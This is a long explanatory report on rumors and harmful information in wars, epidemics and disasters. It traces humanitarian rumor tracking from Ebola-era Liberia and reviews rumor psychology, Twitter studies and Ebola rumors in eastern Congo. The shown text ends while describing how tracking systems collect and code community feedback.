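# Countering AI-generated rumors in wars and humanitarian crises

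## What crisis rumors are and how aid agencies came to track them

Rumors spread in wars, epidemics and natural disasters because people in danger have to decide what to do before they have reliable information. Since the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, aid agencies have run programs, usually called rumor tracking, that collect these rumors from the people who hear them, check them and answer them. Over the same period, researchers in a field called crisis informatics have studied how false reports spread online. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request, has since made false content very easy to create, and it is unclear which of the older methods still work.

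People often have to act on a rumor within minutes. *Rumour has it* (Bugge, 2017), a practice guide for aid workers, describes camps in the Kurdish part of Iraq that emptied overnight in late 2014 on rumors of an attack, after people read on Facebook that insurgents were less than a mile away. Those who left may have moved into greater danger, and aid workers who came to hand out supplies found nobody there.

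### Rumor, misinformation and harmful information

A rumor is an unverified claim that people pass on because it matters to them. It may be true, false or partly true. In Greece, where about 800,000 refugees and migrants arrived in 2015, a rumor spread that the police charged a fee to anyone who reported a crime. Most foreign aid workers dismissed it because nothing of the kind happened in their own countries, according to *Managing Misinformation in a Humanitarian Context* (Fluck, 2019), a manual for the media-development organization Internews. The rumor was true, and it affected whether migrants reported crimes against them.

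Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the person sharing it intends. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads to deceive. Many aid agencies use "misinformation" only for honest mistakes, but it is hard to classify claims by intent because intent can change from one speaker to the next. In Bugge's example, a human trafficker lies to refugees about how easy life is in Europe. A refugee believes him and repeats the claim to family and friends, misleading them without meaning to. An aid worker who hears the claim at that point usually can't tell where it began.

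The two international bodies of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement avoid this problem by using a wider term, "harmful information". The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) brings together the national societies, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) works in armed conflicts. The IFRC's *World Disasters Report 2026* (2026) defines the term as any information that could cause or contribute to harm to a person or an organization. The ICRC (2024) uses a similar definition, which lists physical, psychological, economic and social harm, and acknowledges that no definition is internationally agreed.

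Under either definition, a true statement can count as a rumor. During the Ebola epidemic, a campaign correctly warned West Africans that Ebola kills. Fluck thinks the slogan may have turned people against survivors, because it made them doubt that anyone could come back from the hospital cured. Internews recorded a rumor that anyone who left a treatment center alive was a ghost, and the speaker gave the government's own message as the reason.

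If the problem is defined by harm, almost anything can fall under it, including fair criticism of an aid agency. In *Harmful information*, a page of questions and answers, the ICRC says it usually focuses on what a narrative may do to people's safety and dignity or to the ICRC's own access, rather than on whether the narrative is true. It also accepts that criticism can be legitimate, and it separates such criticism from narratives that "manipulate facts". That distinction depends on the facts, so while harm is a sensible guide to which claims deserve attention first, someone still has to find out whether they are true before deciding what to do.

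### From the 2004 tsunami to the first rumor tracker

Aid agencies' interest in rumors grew out of a different concern, that people in disasters were getting too little information. When an earthquake off Sumatra set off the Indian Ocean tsunami in December 2004, scientists in the region could detect the quake but had no way to warn people on the coasts. Informal contacts sometimes got warnings through. The IFRC's *World Disasters Report 2005* (2005) describes how Vijayakumar Gunasekaran heard about the tsunami on the radio in Singapore and telephoned his family in Nallavadu, on India's east coast. The villagers got all 3,630 residents out in time. Most of them must have heard the warning secondhand and without official confirmation, which made it close to a rumor, although it was true.

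The phrase "information as aid" is usually traced to the 2005 report. In it, the IFRC argued that people need information as much as water, food, medicine or shelter, and that agencies had focused on gathering information for their own use and neglected to exchange it with the people they served. False beliefs were a small part of the argument. One example came from Sri Lanka, where many people feared that the tsunami was a divine punishment, and the Belgian Red Cross responded by explaining the science of tsunamis.

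Survivors also seem to have valued information. After Cyclone Nargis struck Burma in 2008, Kyaw Kyaw, whose house had barely survived, joined two other poor families in scraping together five US dollars for a transistor radio so they could hear the weather report. The story comes from *Left in the dark*, a Humanitarian Practice Network article on how relief operations overlook the need for information. In 2009, UN agencies, Red Cross and Red Crescent bodies, charities and media organizations founded the Communicating with Disaster Affected Communities (CDAC) Network. Its purpose was to get agencies to talk with people in crises instead of mostly broadcasting to them.

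The Ebola epidemic showed how badly broadcasting messages to the public could go. In November 2014 Internews counted more than 300 kinds of messaging or outreach systems in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Many of the messages had not been tested on the people meant to receive them, and Fluck describes rumors that arose when people combined several correct pieces of information incorrectly. Some infected people stayed away from treatment centers because they had heard that the centers spread the disease.

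Internews responded in Liberia with a project called Dey Say, named after the way Liberians introduce a rumor in conversation. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, gave hundreds of health workers, aid staff and volunteers a free number for text messages. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Communication Programs and Internews' *Combating Rumors About Ebola* (2021), anyone in the system who heard a rumor texted it to a central hub, where staff looked for trends and alerted local media. Once the system was fully running, the hub also alerted outreach workers in the area, who could go door to door. Two weekly newsletters, one for aid agencies and one for journalists, carried the main rumors and the checked answers. Bugge says the November assessment led to the launch, but Fluck dates the project from October, so the assessment probably confirmed a plan already under way.

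The first newsletter for journalists, from February 2015, explained the difference between an Ebola vaccine trial and a routine vaccination campaign. The trial had begun in Monrovia on January 31, and two days later the health ministry started vaccinating children under five against measles and other diseases. Parents could easily have concluded that the campaign was the trial, so the newsletter asked reporters to make sure that families understood the difference.

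*Rumor Spread and Control During the West African Ebola Epidemic in Liberia* (Turner, Lisse and colleagues, 2022) compared Dey Say's text messages with newspapers and radio programs from January 2014 to March 2015, and found that rumors appeared in Dey Say before they appeared in either. This is decent evidence that a network of people with phones can pick up a rumor before the press does. But Dey Say's staff were also sending rumors to those same journalists, which may explain some of the lead. An early warning is useful only if the response to it changes what people believe or do, and the comparison didn't measure that.

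Rumor tracking spread fairly quickly. Internews ran similar projects in Nepal after the 2015 earthquake, and in Haiti, Greece and Bangladesh. CDAC published Bugge's guide in 2017, and Internews published its own manual in 2019. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, later drew on both for a checklist, advising its staff that they don't need a dedicated system and can add rumor tracking to their existing complaint lines or social media pages.

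### The infodemic and the 2026 World Disasters Report

COVID-19 brought the subject to a much larger public. In February 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) began to speak of an "infodemic" alongside the epidemic. The IFRC defines an infodemic as an overabundance of information, both accurate and false, that makes it hard for people in a crisis to find reliable guidance. The WHO calls the response infodemic management. It includes social listening (systematically monitoring public conversation, mostly on social media), debunking (correcting a false claim after people have met it) and prebunking (warning people before they meet it). Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, which had more than 300 messaging systems among them in 2014, had already had a small infodemic in this sense. But with COVID-19, health authorities everywhere faced one at the same time, and much of it was visible online.

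In 2005 the IFRC was worried about what people did not know, but its *World Disasters Report* of March 2026 described harmful information as a humanitarian crisis in its own right, one that keeps people from aid and puts aid workers in danger. The report's examples include South Sudan, where rumors of poisoned food led people to avoid aid and led to threats against local Red Cross staff, and Spain, where false stories that the Red Cross was diverting flood aid to migrants fed xenophobic attacks on its volunteers in Valencia.

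Those cases are serious, but "crisis" is the judgment of an organization that is itself a target. The 2026 report rests on case studies and contributions from about 60 organizations, more than 30 of them national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. In it, the IFRC also calls for better evidence on how to measure the harm. Nobody has counted how many people missed treatment or food because of a rumor and compared that with how many missed them because of distance, cost or fighting.

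The wider term also mixes the aim of answering people's questions, such as whether a clinic is safe, with that of restoring an agency's reputation after attacks online, and the two can conflict. The ICRC, IFRC and Swiss Red Cross' *Building the Movement's Strategic and Operational Preparedness to Address Harmful Information* (2026), the background paper for a draft resolution of the whole movement, covers both. It lists lost access to assistance for people in crises, as well as lost funding and damaged neutrality for the movement. The three organizations admit in the paper that their efforts so far have been fragmented. In 2026 the movement set up a shared hub, hosted by the Swiss Red Cross, to coordinate them. The 2005 complaint that agencies handle information mainly for their own needs is relevant when judging what the hub produces.

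### Public posts and recorded speech

Crisis informatics is the academic study of how people use information technology during disasters, epidemics and conflicts. Researchers mostly study public posts, and for many years they used mainly Twitter because they could download tweets in bulk. Each post has a time stamp and often a share count. With enough posts, researchers can follow a rumor minute by minute and distinguish a single item (one post, image, audio clip or video) from a narrative, the story that many items repeat.

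Aid programs mostly collect rumors from conversation. A volunteer talks with people at a water point or in a clinic queue, in their own language, and writes down what they say. Agencies call the result community feedback, and it includes questions, complaints and suggestions as well as claims. Internews counts all of these when it looks for rumors, because it reasons that "is it true that…?" and "the foreigners are leaving soon anyway" both show something people need to know. Dey Say combined conversation with text messages, as health workers and volunteers texted in what they had heard. Internews has published the rumors it processed through Dey Say between March and September 2015, one of the few such collections open to outsiders.

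Public posts leave out people without a phone or a connection, as well as private messaging groups, where the IFRC expects more and more harmful information to travel. A finding about how fast falsehoods spread on a platform therefore can't be applied to a displacement camp without further evidence. Volunteers reach people who are offline, and may hear about a voice message that no researcher could find. But their notes include only what people were willing to tell an aid worker and what the aid worker thought worth writing down, so a count of feedback can't replace a survey. If 200 people mention poisoned food in one district and 100 do in another, the belief isn't necessarily twice as common in the first, which may have had more volunteers.

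### What generative AI can produce

Generative AI systems produce text, pictures, recordings or video from a typed request. Chatbots write fluently in dozens of languages and can turn one claim into hundreds of differently worded messages, so that it seems to come from many people independently. Voice-cloning programs need only a short recording of a person, such as a health minister on the radio, to produce new sentences in the same voice. Video generators make realistic scenes, with sound, of events that never happened. Such images, audio and video are called synthetic media. The IFRC observes that abilities once limited to a few well-funded states and companies are now widely accessible; many of the tools are free or cheap and take no technical skill. Some developers also publish their models for download, and anyone who runs a copy on their own machine can remove the built-in safeguards.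 Newer systems called agents can carry out a series of steps with little supervision, which could include choosing audiences and posting messages as well as writing them. Aid agencies can use the same technology to translate advice or sort feedback. People who want to mislead don't need AI, because an old photograph with a new caption still works, especially in wartime.

### From rumor to answer

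Bugge sums up work with rumors as a cycle of listening, verifying and engaging. Fluck lists four functions for a tracking project: document the rumors, check them, share accurate responses through channels people can reach, and pass what people say to the agencies running the aid. Together, these accounts suggest a sequence that begins when a rumor arises. Someone collects it through a volunteer, a phone line or social listening. Staff decide which claims are most common and which could get someone hurt. They then check the claims with people who would know, such as a doctor or a camp official, and respond to them.

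Generative AI affects some steps in this chain more than others. It can multiply false claims, and the number of items staff have to sort, at almost no cost. But checking a claim about a particular clinic may still take a phone call to the clinic, and the answer still has to come from somebody people trust. For agencies with only a handful of staff on the job, it matters a good deal whether software can speed up the middle of the chain as much as it has sped up the beginning.

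The Greek police fee shows a different kind of failure. Aid workers dismissed the story without checking it because it sounded implausible to them, not because they had too many rumors to handle. Had they checked, they would have found that it was true. A useful response would have been to tell migrants what to expect at the police station and to take the fee up with the authorities.

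## How a rumor starts, spreads and does harm

The families who fled their camps in Iraq in 2014 had minutes to decide and no reliable report to go on. Psychologists began to study such situations closely during the Second World War, when rumors of hidden losses and disloyal neighbors spread across the United States.

### Importance times ambiguity

The American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed the best-known theory in their 1947 book *The Psychology of Rumor*. The amount of rumor in circulation, they wrote, varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned times the ambiguity of the evidence:

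R ≈ i × a

In the formula R = i × a, the amount of rumor (R) is importance (i) multiplied by ambiguity (a). *A Model to Measure the Spread Power of Rumors* (2020) explains that the formula multiplies the two because there is no rumor if either one is zero. Suppose each is scored from 0 to 10. If a whole town watched a bridge collapse, the collapse might score 10 for importance and 0 for ambiguity. Multiplying these scores gives 0, which predicts no rumor about whether the bridge fell. That is closer to the truth than the sum, 10, which would predict a lot of rumor.

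Multiplying importance by ambiguity also implies that clear information does the most good when the stakes are high. Cutting ambiguity from 6 to 3 lowers the product by 30 if importance is 10, but by only 6 if importance is 2. An aid agency can't make an approaching armed group matter less to people in a camp, but it can sometimes find out where the group is and tell them.

But nobody has such a scale, and the formula is better read as a sketch than as a measured law. In an encyclopedia entry titled *Rumor*, the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani thought it named the right variables but noted that no one had demonstrated the exact relationship between them. Some evidence fits the formula. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumor in a girls' school after the principal abruptly removed four students from class. With uncertainty widespread,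 the rumor traveled much further when the issue was important to the girls. A formula that added the two factors would predict the same thing, though, so the result doesn't show whether they should be multiplied. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga et al., 2017), a survey of the field, cites earlier research that goes against the formula, in which people spread the least important rumors more. One possible reason is that people are more careful about repeating a claim when a lot depends on it.

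Later researchers mostly added the state of mind of the person deciding whether to pass the story on, which the formula leaves out. The psychologist Chorus added the public's critical thinking, which works against a rumor. Others looked at anxiety and belief. Pezzo and Beckstead, in *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*, studied rumors that followed a college student's sudden death from meningitis and rumors during the sniper shootings around Washington, DC. In both cases, people were much more likely to pass on a rumor they believed. Anxiety usually had no overall effect, although it mattered in combination with belief. *Factors Influencing Rumour Re-Spreading in a Public Health Crisis* looked at middle-aged and older people and a COVID-19 rumor about rinsing the mouth with brine. It found that anxiety influenced whether people passed the rumor on partly by affecting how much they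 believed it. If that is right, frightened people are still selective about what they repeat, and what makes a claim believable to them matters a good deal.

### What happens to a story as people retell it

Allport and Postman also ran experiments on how stories change, which they describe in *The Basic Psychology of Rumor* (1945). Someone described a picture, giving about twenty details, to a volunteer who couldn't see it. The volunteer repeated the description to a second person, and so on through six or seven people. More than forty groups took part. About 70% of the details were gone after five or six retellings, and the surviving ones tended to fit what the tellers expected. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with this picture, the razor had moved to the Black man's hand by the final telling.

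This result, familiar from the party game of telephone, suggests that rumors get shorter and less accurate as they spread. Field studies often found otherwise. Schachter and Burdick saw no distortion in the rumor they planted. Shibutani cites Theodore Caplow's study of American soldiers in the South Pacific, where many rumors became more accurate as they spread. The soldiers checked what they heard, dropped details that officers denied, and stopped listening to people who had been wrong before.

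The difference probably arises because volunteers in the experiment couldn't ask questions. Allport and Postman acknowledged this limit, but they expected fear and hatred to make real rumors even more distorted than theirs. Caplow's soldiers had strong reasons to care and still distorted rumors less than the volunteers did. They also had time to check and colleagues to ask, which people in a camp at midnight may not have. A message forwarded by phone, however, keeps every detail of the original, including the wrong ones.

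### When official news fails

Shibutani called rumor "improvised news", the title of his 1966 book. In his account, when people need more news than officials and the media supply, they pool what they know and settle on the explanation that seems most plausible. He saw this as ordinary group problem-solving and objected to treating rumor as a disease of communication. According to *Rumor, Trust and Civil Society*, people often pass on a rumor as a question because they want someone to confirm it.

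People who solve a problem as a group can still get the answer wrong. German soldiers who invaded Belgium in 1914 had expected no resistance and were shocked by the Belgian army's guerrilla tactics. They remembered stories of French irregular fighters from the war of 1870, and concluded that Catholic priests were urging civilians to murder them and that the church towers held machine guns. The rumor explained what they had seen and fitted what they already believed about civilians in enemy country.

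Shibutani compared many cases and found that the accuracy of the accounts people accepted depended on how excited they were. When people are mildly excited, they talk through established networks and judge reports critically, so the accounts they accept are reasonably accurate. In a catastrophe or a mob, new channels of communication form and people act on reports they would otherwise question. A week after floods hit Port Jervis, New York, in 1955, a rumor that a dam was about to break sent people streaming out of town. Most people turned first to friends and relatives, but some warned anyone within range.

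Supplying more news, and sooner, works when people are short of news, but that is only one of the causes of ambiguity that Allport and Postman identified. People may also have conflicting reports, none more credible than another, or they may not believe a clear official report, in which case another one adds little. Allport and Postman observed that rumors in the United States subsided as confidence in the news services grew during the war, although the country was also winning by then, which must have calmed people too.

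### What official denials achieve

Rumors about Pearl Harbor provided an early test of a denial. After the Japanese attack in December 1941, stories circulated that the fleet was "wiped out" and that Washington was hiding it. On February 20, 1942, Allport and Postman asked about 200 college students whether the losses were greater than the official report had stated, and 68% thought they were. Three days later, President Roosevelt gave a radio speech devoted to denying the rumors. On February 25, Allport and Postman asked a comparable group the same question. About 44% of the students who had heard or read the speech still believed the losses were greater, compared with about two thirds of the others.

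Students chose whether to listen, so those who did may have trusted the president more to begin with, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. If the speech had changed nobody's mind, the share of believers among students who missed it should have risen above 68%. It didn't noticeably rise, so the speech probably persuaded some students, unless very few heard it. But the losses were indeed greater than the first official report had stated, as the Navy showed in a fuller account published a year after the attack.

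Shibutani was more pessimistic. He thought denials usually fail because a rumor doesn't develop unless it is plausible, and that censorship makes things worse by increasing demand for unofficial news. The only method he thought seemed to work was convincing people that the enemy had a powerful propaganda machine, so that they would blame any inconvenient report on it. This would work equally well against true reports, so it is a poor model for an aid agency.

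*A War of (Mis)Information* (Huang, 2017), a more recent study of rumors in an authoritarian country, reconciles the two views fairly well. Official rebuttals reduced belief in the particular rumor but rarely restored people's confidence in the government. Rebuttals worked better with strong evidence or the backing of an independent, widely trusted figure, but governments find these very hard to obtain. A health ministry could therefore convince people that one rumor is false and be no better placed to counter the next.

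### Who believes rumors in a war

Many wartime rumors are about who is to blame. Allport and Postman report that 66% of 1,000 rumors gathered across the United States in 1942 expressed hostility toward some group, such as an ally, the army or a minority. Another 25% expressed fear, and only 2% expressed a wish. They argued that people repeat such stories because the stories both explain and relieve their distress.

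*Rumor Has It* (Greenhill and Oppenheim, 2017) examines why some people believe a rumor and others reject it, using original surveys from parts of Thailand and the Philippines where insurgents were active. Belief varied widely among respondents. It depended on their worldview, how threatened they felt, and whether they had come across the rumor before. Education, income, age and gender did not explain who believed.

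The absence of an education effect suggests that ignorance is not why people believe rumors, in which case a school-based information campaign would miss the cause. The finding about earlier exposure is harder to interpret, because people who have heard a rumor before may live among people who already believe it, and that may influence them more than the repetition does. Repetition probably still contributes, since psychologists have known since the 1970s that repeating a statement makes it more believable.

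The surveys also showed that people who were more receptive to rumors were more likely to think the conflict could not be resolved. Greenhill and Oppenheim suggest that rumors can therefore obstruct peace as well as help to start violence. But years of fighting could equally explain the link, by making people both hopeless and ready to believe the worst of the other side.

*How Narratives and Evidence Influence Rumor Belief in Conflict Zones* (2020), a study of Syria, argues that competing elites try to define how civilians understand the war, which makes new information harder to judge. *Are socio-demographic and economic characteristics good predictors of misinformation during an epidemic?* examined Liberia, which was not at war, during the West African Ebola epidemic. It found that trust in the government was the most important predictor of who was misinformed. The study notes that Liberia's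 weak institutions and long history of distrust may limit how far this result applies elsewhere.

### How rumors spread on Twitter

Twitter let researchers follow rumors without planting them. In *Twitter Under Crisis* (2010), Marcelo Mendoza, Barbara Poblete and Carlos Castillo compared false rumors with confirmed reports in the days after the Chilean earthquake of February 2010. Users questioned or denied the false rumors much more often than the true reports. This looked like the skepticism Caplow found among soldiers, on a larger scale, and it encouraged computer scientists to build software that uses such reactions to flag dubious claims.

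The evidence from the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing is less hopeful. Amateur investigators online identified innocent people as suspects. Kate Starbird and colleagues studied several false rumors from the bombing and found that users posted corrections, but far fewer than the tweets repeating the rumors. The two findings are compatible, because many people may doubt a claim in public while most of those who see it never see the doubts.

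The most widely cited figures on speed and reach come from a 2018 study in *Science* by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. They found that true stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false ones routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000 (quoted in Hayes 2018, *Rumor, Social Media, and the Question of Knowledge*). The users who spread false news had significantly fewer followers and were generally less active, so famous accounts weren't responsible for the difference. But the study covered news in general, with politics prominent, and the higher range applies only to the top 1% of false stories.

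In *Rumors Have Rules*, Spiro and Starbird (2023) used the old theories and a decade of online cases to build a checklist for judging which rumors will spread. The checklist takes importance and ambiguity from Allport and Postman, and lack of trust in official information from Shibutani. It adds other factors, including novelty, emotion, repetition, apparent visual evidence, and whether people can take part.

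Spiro and Starbird's main example is from 1954, when drivers in Bellingham, Washington, noticed small pits in their windshields. As word spread, people in other towns inspected their own cars and found pits too, because they had never looked so closely before. Many blamed fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. The rumor faded after scientists and local authorities, whom people then trusted, refuted the main theories. The checklist fits this case well, but it is easy to explain a rumor that has already spread. A better test would be to score new rumors before they spread. Spiro and Starbird designed the checklist for US elections, though they think it could help in other crises.

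They also prefer the word "rumor" to "misinformation" because officials can respond to a rumor before they know whether it is true. Officials who call a claim false lose credibility if it turns out to be right.

### From belief to harm in North Kivu

The tenth Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, declared in August 2018, is the best-studied case of rumors and illness in a war zone. By June 2020 it had caused 3,470 cases and 2,280 deaths, and armed men had attacked treatment centers and killed health workers.

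Patrick Vinck and colleagues surveyed adults in Beni and Butembo, two cities at the center of the Ebola outbreak, from September 1 to 16, 2018. Everyone they asked had heard of the outbreak, but only 61.5% trusted health workers and 63.3% said they would take a vaccine. People who had little trust in institutions, and people who believed false claims about Ebola, were less likely to accept vaccination or seek formal medical care. *Knowledge and beliefs about Ebola virus in a conflict-affected area* reports a second survey, across North Kivu province, in which 83% trusted health workers and 85% said they would take the vaccine. That survey covered a wider area, including Goma, so the higher figures may reflect real differences between places, and neither survey's results should be applied to eastern Congo as a whole.

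Vinck and colleagues' survey shows that false beliefs and avoidance of care went together, but not that one caused the other. Someone whom a clinic has overcharged or treated badly may stay away for that reason, and may also find it easy to believe that the staff are poisoning patients. Correcting the belief would then change little. Or a person may decide against the vaccine first and then use a rumor to justify the decision. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these possibilities.

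People also may not tell an interviewer what they think. In *Local perspectives on Ebola during its tenth outbreak in DR Congo* (Muzembo, Ntontolo and colleagues, 2020), some participants reported that when asked whether Ebola existed in the Kivus, they said yes to a stranger but expressed doubt or denial to someone they knew. If many people do this, surveys underestimate disbelief.

The study by Muzembo and colleagues helps explain how beliefs could lead to harm. In August and September 2019, the team interviewed 60 people, including teachers, clergy, political figures and Ebola responders, and held ten discussion groups with 50 community members. Participants described people who refused vaccination because they feared infertility or saw it as part of a genocide, and others with symptoms who went to pastors or traditional healers instead of treatment centers. A teacher was afraid to go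 to a hospital even with signs of malaria, because of the risk of catching Ebola there, and a count of Ebola deaths would not include that sort of harm.

Several rumors started from things people could see. Many patients died in the treatment centers, and burial teams used opaque bags and kept families away, so people suspected that staff were selling organs. The government said it postponed the 2018 election in Beni and Butembo because of the outbreak, and participants took this as evidence that politicians had invented the disease. Some responders reportedly used the slogan "no Ebola, no job".

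The researchers picked participants who could speak in depth, so the study can't show how common any belief was. Only 10 of the 110 participants came from the Kivus, and none of those 10 had been directly affected by an Ebola case. Much of what the study reports about the outbreak zone is therefore what people elsewhere had heard, and is partly rumor itself. Belief in a plot was also not consistently linked to behavior. Well-educated believers still tended to support prevention and medical care, while other believers said they avoided both.

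Muzembo and colleagues suggest that people who distrust the authorities may be quicker to believe a rumor about them, and that the rumor may then reduce their trust further. This cycle is plausible, but the study's interviews took place over two months and couldn't trace it over time.

### Ignorance or distrust

Some people who work on epidemics think "misinformation" is the wrong name for the problem. In June 2026, after a crowd in the Congolese town of Mongbwalu burned down an Ebola treatment tent, Shamasunder (2026) criticized the response in *Ebola Outbreak: a Crisis of History, Not Misinformation* for turning to more education and correction, which assumes people resist because they don't understand Ebola. Shamasunder argues that they have good reasons for distrust. They lived through decades of violence and mining that benefited other people, got little help when their children had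 malaria, and then watched outsiders arrive to fight a single disease.

Shamasunder accepts that some of the rumors are plainly false, including the claims that Ebola is a hoax or that responders spread it, but objects to treating the false claim as the root of the problem. In Guinea during the West African epidemic, families hid the sick and buried the dead at night. Responders persuaded opposition politicians to support the campaign, sent anthropologists to listen, and redesigned burials with the communities. Enough people eventually cooperated, including some who may still have doubted that Ebola was real. If so, responders changed those people's behavior without first changing their beliefs. But the account comes from people who helped run the response, and it doesn't compare Guinea with places that took a different approach.

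The evidence on how much people know about Ebola is mixed. *Community trust of government and non-governmental organizations during the 2014-16 Ebola epidemic*, a survey of 1,433 people in three Liberian townships, found that respondents did well on a quiz about the disease, so a lack of facts can't have been the main cause of distrust there. But in the North Kivu survey, only 26% named infected people as a way that Ebola spreads. Someone who doesn't know that could catch the disease while nursing a relative, even if they trust the health ministry. Muzembo and colleagues found similar gaps far from the outbreak, where few participants knew that touching the body of an Ebola victim was dangerous.

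False beliefs can also kill people whose distrust is reasonable. A Liberian from Lofa County, interviewed for *Contextualizing Risk Perception and Trust in the Community-Based Response to Ebola Virus*, recalled people who thought that the food and water in the Ebola treatment units would kill them. "Most of our people died because of denial," the respondent said. That is one person's judgment, and many patients treated in 2014 still died. But a patient who stayed at home out of fear could infect the family, whether that fear came from a lie, a misunderstanding or a memory of how the government had behaved.

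The two sides disagree more about what to do first than about the harm. Distrust seems to better explain why stories of plots and organ theft sound plausible, and Muzembo and colleagues warn that correcting rumors alone can do additional harm. Not knowing how the virus spreads is easier to fix, provided people will listen to the person explaining it. In Lofa County, that person was often a survivor. The same respondent described talking to neighbors who were afraid of the treatment units, and said some of them were alive because they had listened.

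## How rumors are collected, sorted and checked

In Lofa County, survivors who talked with frightened neighbors could hear what those neighbors believed and reply at once. An agency responsible for a whole province can't depend on chance conversations, so it needs an organized way to learn what people believe.

### How much to set up before listening

Fluck and Bugge, who wrote the two main guides to this work, disagree about how to begin. Fluck sets eleven minimum standards for a tracking project's four functions, and several apply before the first conversation. Staff find out which languages people speak at home, where they get their news and whom they trust. They involve a varied group of local people in decisions and protect the database with a password. Everyone, including drivers, attends training on sexual exploitation and abuse, because someone who starts by talking about food may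 go on to report abuse.

Once the project is running, collectors ask open questions and write down the replies as close to word for word as they can. A fact-checker confirms the team's answer to each rumor with at least two reliable sources, and the team regularly asks people whether these answers are useful. This takes a fairly large staff. Fluck lists seven roles as essential, including a data analyst, a fact-checker, a translator and someone to attend other agencies' meetings.

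Fluck advises against collecting rumors until staff can check and answer them, because people soon stop trusting a project that collects their questions without answering them. Bugge prefers a "good enough" approach, in which an agency takes a few simple steps immediately and improves on them later. The agency can end every survey or meeting by asking what people are talking about, put rumors on the agenda of staff meetings, and ask its drivers and security officers what they have heard. If it already has a complaints line, it can add a category for rumors.

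Bugge's approach seems better suited to the first weeks of a war or an epidemic. The tracker that Internews built for Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh in 2018 took about three months to set up, and Fluck notes that the team had already started collecting data by then. Agencies are most likely to lose trust, as Fluck fears, when they publicly invite questions. Staff who write down what they hear during other work raise fewer expectations.

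UNHCR's *How can I handle rumors and misinformation on SM?* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of rumor tracking: stand-alone trackers, trackers that form part of a larger system, and tracking that is a by-product of other work, such as a complaints desk. Whichever kind staff choose, UNHCR's *Rumour tracking* advises them to decide in advance what it will cover, since no agency can watch the whole internet.

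Asking people directly for rumors doesn't work well. People don't think of a claim they believe as a rumor, and they may not want to discuss gossip with a stranger. Fluck suggests asking people what they think aid workers need to know, or whether they have heard anything they aren't sure is true.

### Four ways of collecting rumors

Dey Say, the Liberian Ebola project (some sources spell it DeySay or DeySey), relied on people whose jobs already put them in touch with the public. According to Fluck, its network had 2,500 members, including religious leaders, journalists, Red Cross volunteers and staff of Ebola treatment centers. UNICEF provided the short number for their texts, which would otherwise have cost hundreds of dollars a month.

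The hub's staff then had to work out why people were repeating a story. In Internews' *Humanitarian Newsletter* (2015), they attributed one rumor to a lack of trust in the system. They advised the government to keep people informed about how it would declare Liberia free of Ebola and to be open about how it paid out the response money.

*Real-Time Tracking of COVID-19 Rumors Using Community-Based Methods in Côte d'Ivoire* (Tibbels, Dosso and colleagues, 2021) describes a smaller system that started ten days before the country's first COVID-19 case. Its 20 community contributors, in the two largest cities, received two days of training and a little phone credit. Whenever they heard a rumor, they sent it in by WhatsApp, as text or a voice message, even if they had sent the same one before. Each contributor had a separate thread with the project so they wouldn't pick up rumors from one another.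 Operators at national health hotlines logged what callers told them, which brought in rumors from the rest of the country.

The Red Cross ran a far bigger operation in eastern Congo during the Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020. More than 800 volunteers worked across 29 health zones, according to *New Mixed Methods Approach for Monitoring Community Perceptions of Ebola and Response* (Earle-Richardson, Erlach and colleagues, 2021). Each pair of volunteers visited 15 homes to talk about the disease. One led the conversation while the other wrote down any questions, beliefs, suggestions or thanks. Residents chose what to bring up, since the volunteers didn't interview them. Team leaders had instructions to stop for the day if a neighborhood grew tense.

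The fourth system, run by the Africa Infodemic Response Alliance, a WHO-hosted network, monitors mostly online sources. The alliance's *Infodemic Insights Report* (2026) describes the method. Analysts search news sites and social media for lists of keywords, using tools such as NewsWhip and Google Trends. They discard duplicates and irrelevant items and sort the rest by health topic and by type of problem, such as a false claim, an unanswered question or a mistake in the press. They also read the comments under posts, because a count of likes and shares doesn't show what people meant. More than 350 health communicators and fact-checkers send in what they come across, and the alliance also monitors what people say offline in Congo, Kenya and Nigeria.

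| System | Where the material comes from | Volume | Delay before staff report on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dey Say, Liberia | Text messages from a network of 2,500 people | No total in Internews' manual | Up to a week (weekly newsletters) |
| Côte d'Ivoire tracker | 20 contributors and hotline operators | 1,757 rumors in 6 months | Analysis every 3 days, meeting every week |
| Red Cross, eastern Congo | More than 800 volunteers | 292,232 comments in 19 months | Up to a week (weekly summaries) |
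| Africa Infodemic Response Alliance | Online content and more than 350 informants | 2,358 articles on the three busiest topics in 2 months | 10 days after the end of the period |

The difference in volume between Congo and Côte d'Ivoire seems to come mostly from the number of people collecting comments and rumors. The Ivorian contributors supplied 70% of the rumors, or about ten a month each. In Congo, only 35% of the comments were rumors, beliefs or observations, so 800 volunteers would have averaged about seven of these a month each. The comparison is rough because the number of active volunteers varied.

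The alliance's figures are not comparable with the others or with each other. It found 1,062 articles about mpox, a viral disease, in January and February 2026, but counted 5,271 items about mpox on X alone. It warns that articles and items are different units and that the platform figures only indicate where people are talking.

It also takes much longer to report. WHO's *AIRA Reports*, the alliance's list of publications, includes an issue for almost every week of May and June 2025. The 2026 issue covered two months and came out on March 10, by which time a rumor from New Year's Day was 68 days old. That is too late to tell a town whether a road is safe, but the delay doesn't matter much for slow-moving problems. Since July 2025, the alliance has noted in report after report that people confuse lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV, with a cure.

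### Turning remarks into data

Several thousand comments are hard to use until they are sorted, so staff code them, giving each comment one or more labels from a fixed list. In Côte d'Ivoire, the database recorded each rumor's date, district and source (a contributor or a hotline), and operators then added topic codes such as "prevention" or "government response". If no code fitted, data managers chose "other" and could propose a new one. When the team adopted a new code, they also applied it to earlier rumors.

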